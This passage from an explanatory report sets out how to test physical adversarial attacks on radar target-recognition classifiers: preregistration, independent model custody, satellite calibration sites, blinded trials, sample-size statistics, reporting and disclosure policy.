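The team has to settle on the final attack before collecting any data. Lemeire and colleagues tried four search algorithms, whose average fooling rates ranged from 35.0% to 63.6%, and then tuned the best one to reach 69.1%. That is fine during development, but a team that flew many variants and reported only the best would overstate its success, because part of that variant's advantage would be luck. To prevent this, the team can put the layout, the analysis code and the rules for discarding bad passes into one file and publish the file's cryptographic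 hash, a short string that changes if anybody edits the file. Reviewers can later use the hash to confirm that the plan stayed the same, and it doesn't reveal the layout.

A black-box claim also requires that the attackers never had access to the tested model or its training images, which can help them even if they develop the attack on a different network. The attacks in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* lost about half their success without measured images. An independent party should therefore hold the model and its training data, and give the attackers no results until the flights are over. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), similarly requires a test set that developers never receive and that shares no examples with the training data.

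If random objects do as well as optimised ones, the claim of an adversarial attack has failed, and satellite images will not rescue it.

### Satellite passes over an instrumented site

Satellites have a different radar, a different viewing geometry and often third-party processing software. They also pass over on a fixed schedule whatever the weather, so conditions vary without the evaluators having to arrange it.

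The Queensland reflectors are a good precedent for working in stages. Garthwaite and colleagues built 18 prototypes of different sizes and measured them from many angles on a ground test range. They then set up the prototypes in a temporary network near Canberra and checked how they appeared in data from four satellites. They chose the 1.5 m design for most of a permanent array of 40 only after these tests. Geoscience Australia, the government agency that runs the array, says a defence research organisation individually measured nine of the 1.5 m reflectors. According to AuScope's *Ten years on the radar*, the array received $1 million in funding. European, Japanese and Indian space agencies have used it to check their satellites.

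In an attack test, a few permanent reflectors well away from the vehicle would show whether each image is sound. If they have the expected brightness and position but the classifier still identifies the vehicle correctly, the attack has failed on that pass. If the reflectors look wrong, the evaluators should discard the pass, under a rule they wrote before seeing any classifier output.

*GA Calibration Validation Update* (Thankappan, 2026) quotes an assessment that the Queensland site has one significant disadvantage, which is that all its reflectors face satellites on northbound passes, ruling out comparisons with southbound ones. An attack test also needs both directions, because satellites image different sides of the vehicle on northbound and southbound passes. A smaller site at Yarragadee in Western Australia has one reflector for each direction. SARCalNet, an international initiative,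 is compiling a database of calibration sites and standard methods, which could help evaluators find a suitable site. India's space agency, ISRO, has assessed both the Queensland array and one at Rosamond in California for calibrating the NISAR satellite.

A satellite that repeats the same track observes a parked vehicle from almost the same direction every time. Ten passes would test the attack on ten days but from only one angle. To cover more angles, the evaluators could use several tracks or turn the vehicle and its reflectors together between passes.

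### A blinded trial on the real chain

In the last stage, the owner tests the attack on the system in service or on an exact copy. *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires testers to evaluate an AI model together with the rest of the system and its users. They must also consider whether compressing or converting the model for operational hardware has changed its behaviour. DoD requires survivability tests to include evasion, its term for deceiving an AI system.

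A coordinator would mix altered vehicles, unaltered ones, decoys and empty sites into the ordinary flow of requests. The analysts should have agreed in advance to unannounced trials but should not know which images belong to one. A small control team holds the answer key and can withdraw a false report before anyone acts on it. If a false report gets past this team, the trial has to stop for safety.

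The trial should measure the share of vehicles for which the user receives a wrong identity or no report. The think tank CNAS (2025) points out that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with operational performance. Even a clear success applies only to the version tested, so the owner would need to repeat at least part of the trial after retraining.

### How many passes are enough?

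Suppose the attack succeeds on nine of ten independent passes. The exact 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%. Its lower end is the rate p at which nine or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end the rate at which nine or fewer would:

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.555

1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.997

The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 71% to 109%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the shortcut is unreliable far more often than textbooks suggest. For small samples they recommend intervals such as the Wilson interval, which here gives 60% to 98%. The exact interval tends to be wider than necessary, but its coverage of the true rate never falls below the stated confidence level, so it is a reasonable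 choice when safety is at stake.

An attack that fails on 30 consecutive passes could still work almost one time in ten, because a true success rate of 9.5% would leave a 5% chance of seeing no success in 30 passes. Ruling out a rate of 1% at the same level of confidence would take 299 passes without a success, but an owner who worries only about rates above 20% could stop after 14. The evaluators therefore need to decide what success rate matters before they can say when to stop testing.

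Detecting a smaller difference between conditions takes more passes. If the simulated SAIPAS rates of 69.1% for optimised layouts and 7.4% for random ones held in flight, about a dozen independent passes per condition would give at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 50% and 30%, the same chance would take roughly 100 passes per condition. According to DoD's simulation manual, this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, should come before testing begins.

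All these figures assume independent passes, and views of one vehicle are not independent. They share its dents, its equipment, the ground under it and any error in placing the reflectors. If the outcomes of any two views have a correlation ρ, then m views carry less information than m independent ones by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 360 views of one vehicle with a correlation of 0.1 between views, the design effect is 1 + 359 × 0.1 = 36.9, so the 360 views are equivalent to about ten independent ones. With a fooling rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 29 percentage points, whereas treating the views as independent would give 5. Adding more views of the same vehicle hardly helps, because at this correlation they can never be equivalent to more than ten independent views. Thirty views of each of twelve vehicles, also 360 in total, would be equivalent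 to about 92.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. No one seems to have measured the correlation for a SAR attack, and estimating it requires several vehicles. The correlation is probably higher between neighbouring angles than between opposite sides, a difference the simple formula leaves out.

More passes reduce random error but not systematic error, and DoD requires simulation reports to distinguish the two. If the crew puts every reflector 10 cm too far forward, a thousand passes will give a precise result for the wrong layout.

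### What a report should state

Readers can judge a result only if they know the conditions behind it. ESA (2021), in workshop slides on natural calibration sites, notes that the strength of the echo may vary with frequency band and polarisation, and that the season may matter too. *DoD Manual 5000.101* asks testers to track versions of the data and model, separate real data from synthetic and record unexpected outcomes. A report on an attack should include at least the following:

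- The radar's band, bandwidth, polarisation, imaging mode and resolution, and the processing software with its settings.
- The azimuth and incidence angle of every pass, since a range such as "0° to 360°" can hide large gaps.
- Wind, rain, soil moisture and season, and what the vehicle stood on.
- The exact version of the model, its training data, its confidence threshold and any changes made to fit it onto operational hardware.
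- What the attackers knew, how many attacks they tried beforehand, and how far the objects were from their planned positions.
- Every failure, including cancelled flights, discarded passes and layouts that did not work.
- For each condition, the number of vehicles missed, mislabelled, marked "unknown" and wrongly reported to the user.

Counts are better than percentages alone because readers can use them to calculate their own intervals. The report should also give results for each vehicle so that others can estimate the correlation.

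### Permission to fly and to transmit

An aircraft or drone needs clearance to fly, and its radar needs a licence to transmit. A military range may already have both, which is one reason to test there. Satellite operators hold the licences for their satellites, so a team that buys images mainly needs the landowner's consent to place its test objects.

Attacks that transmit a signal are harder to authorise. The jamming signal that Zhang and colleagues propose for hiding ships could interfere with other users of the band, and many countries forbid private jamming. Even for calibration, Garthwaite and colleagues chose passive reflectors over transponders, partly because transponders would have needed transmission licences for many years. A team can still test much of a jamming attack in a shielded chamber, or by feeding the signal into a receiver through a cable.

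Reflectors emit no signal, but any radar satellite that passes at a suitable angle will record them, and Sentinel-1's images are public. A team that needs to keep its layout secret would have to cover the reflectors or turn them away between tests.

### Open or restricted publication?

Academic attack research is fairly open. Zhang and colleagues have published the code for their ship-detection attack, Bowen Peng's team has released its code and network weights, and Lemeire and colleagues plan to release theirs once a journal accepts the paper. Military rules are more restrictive. DoD's simulation manual requires testers to protect, for as long as the programme lasts, any validation report that reveals an exploitable vulnerability.

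The best argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes, as they did in the code behind some Bayesian defences. Openness also lets other owners learn that their classifiers may have the same weakness. Publishing failed attacks would also correct any exaggerated picture of the threat.

But a validated attack is more dangerous to publish than a simulated one. Anyone with the layout could copy it in sheet metal, while the system's owner might need months to collect new images, retrain the network and test it again. An opponent could use the success rate alone to judge whether an attack is worth attempting, and could learn from a reported failure which systems to avoid.

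These concerns apply mostly to different parts of the work, so a compromise is possible. The team could publish its methods, controls and statistics, along with full results for public networks. It would withhold the layouts and anything that identifies an operational system, but let independent reviewers examine them under supervision. The weakness of this arrangement is that the system's owner has a motive to classify an embarrassing result. That risk would be smaller if the team and the owner agreed before the first flight on what to publish, whatever the result.

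A team that finds a working attack should tell the system's owner first. If the weakness lies in a public network, the team should also tell the network's maintainers and any other users it can identify. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A recognition system may take longer to repair, and adversarial training may fix only part of the problem. In the meantime, the owner can warn analysts what to look for.
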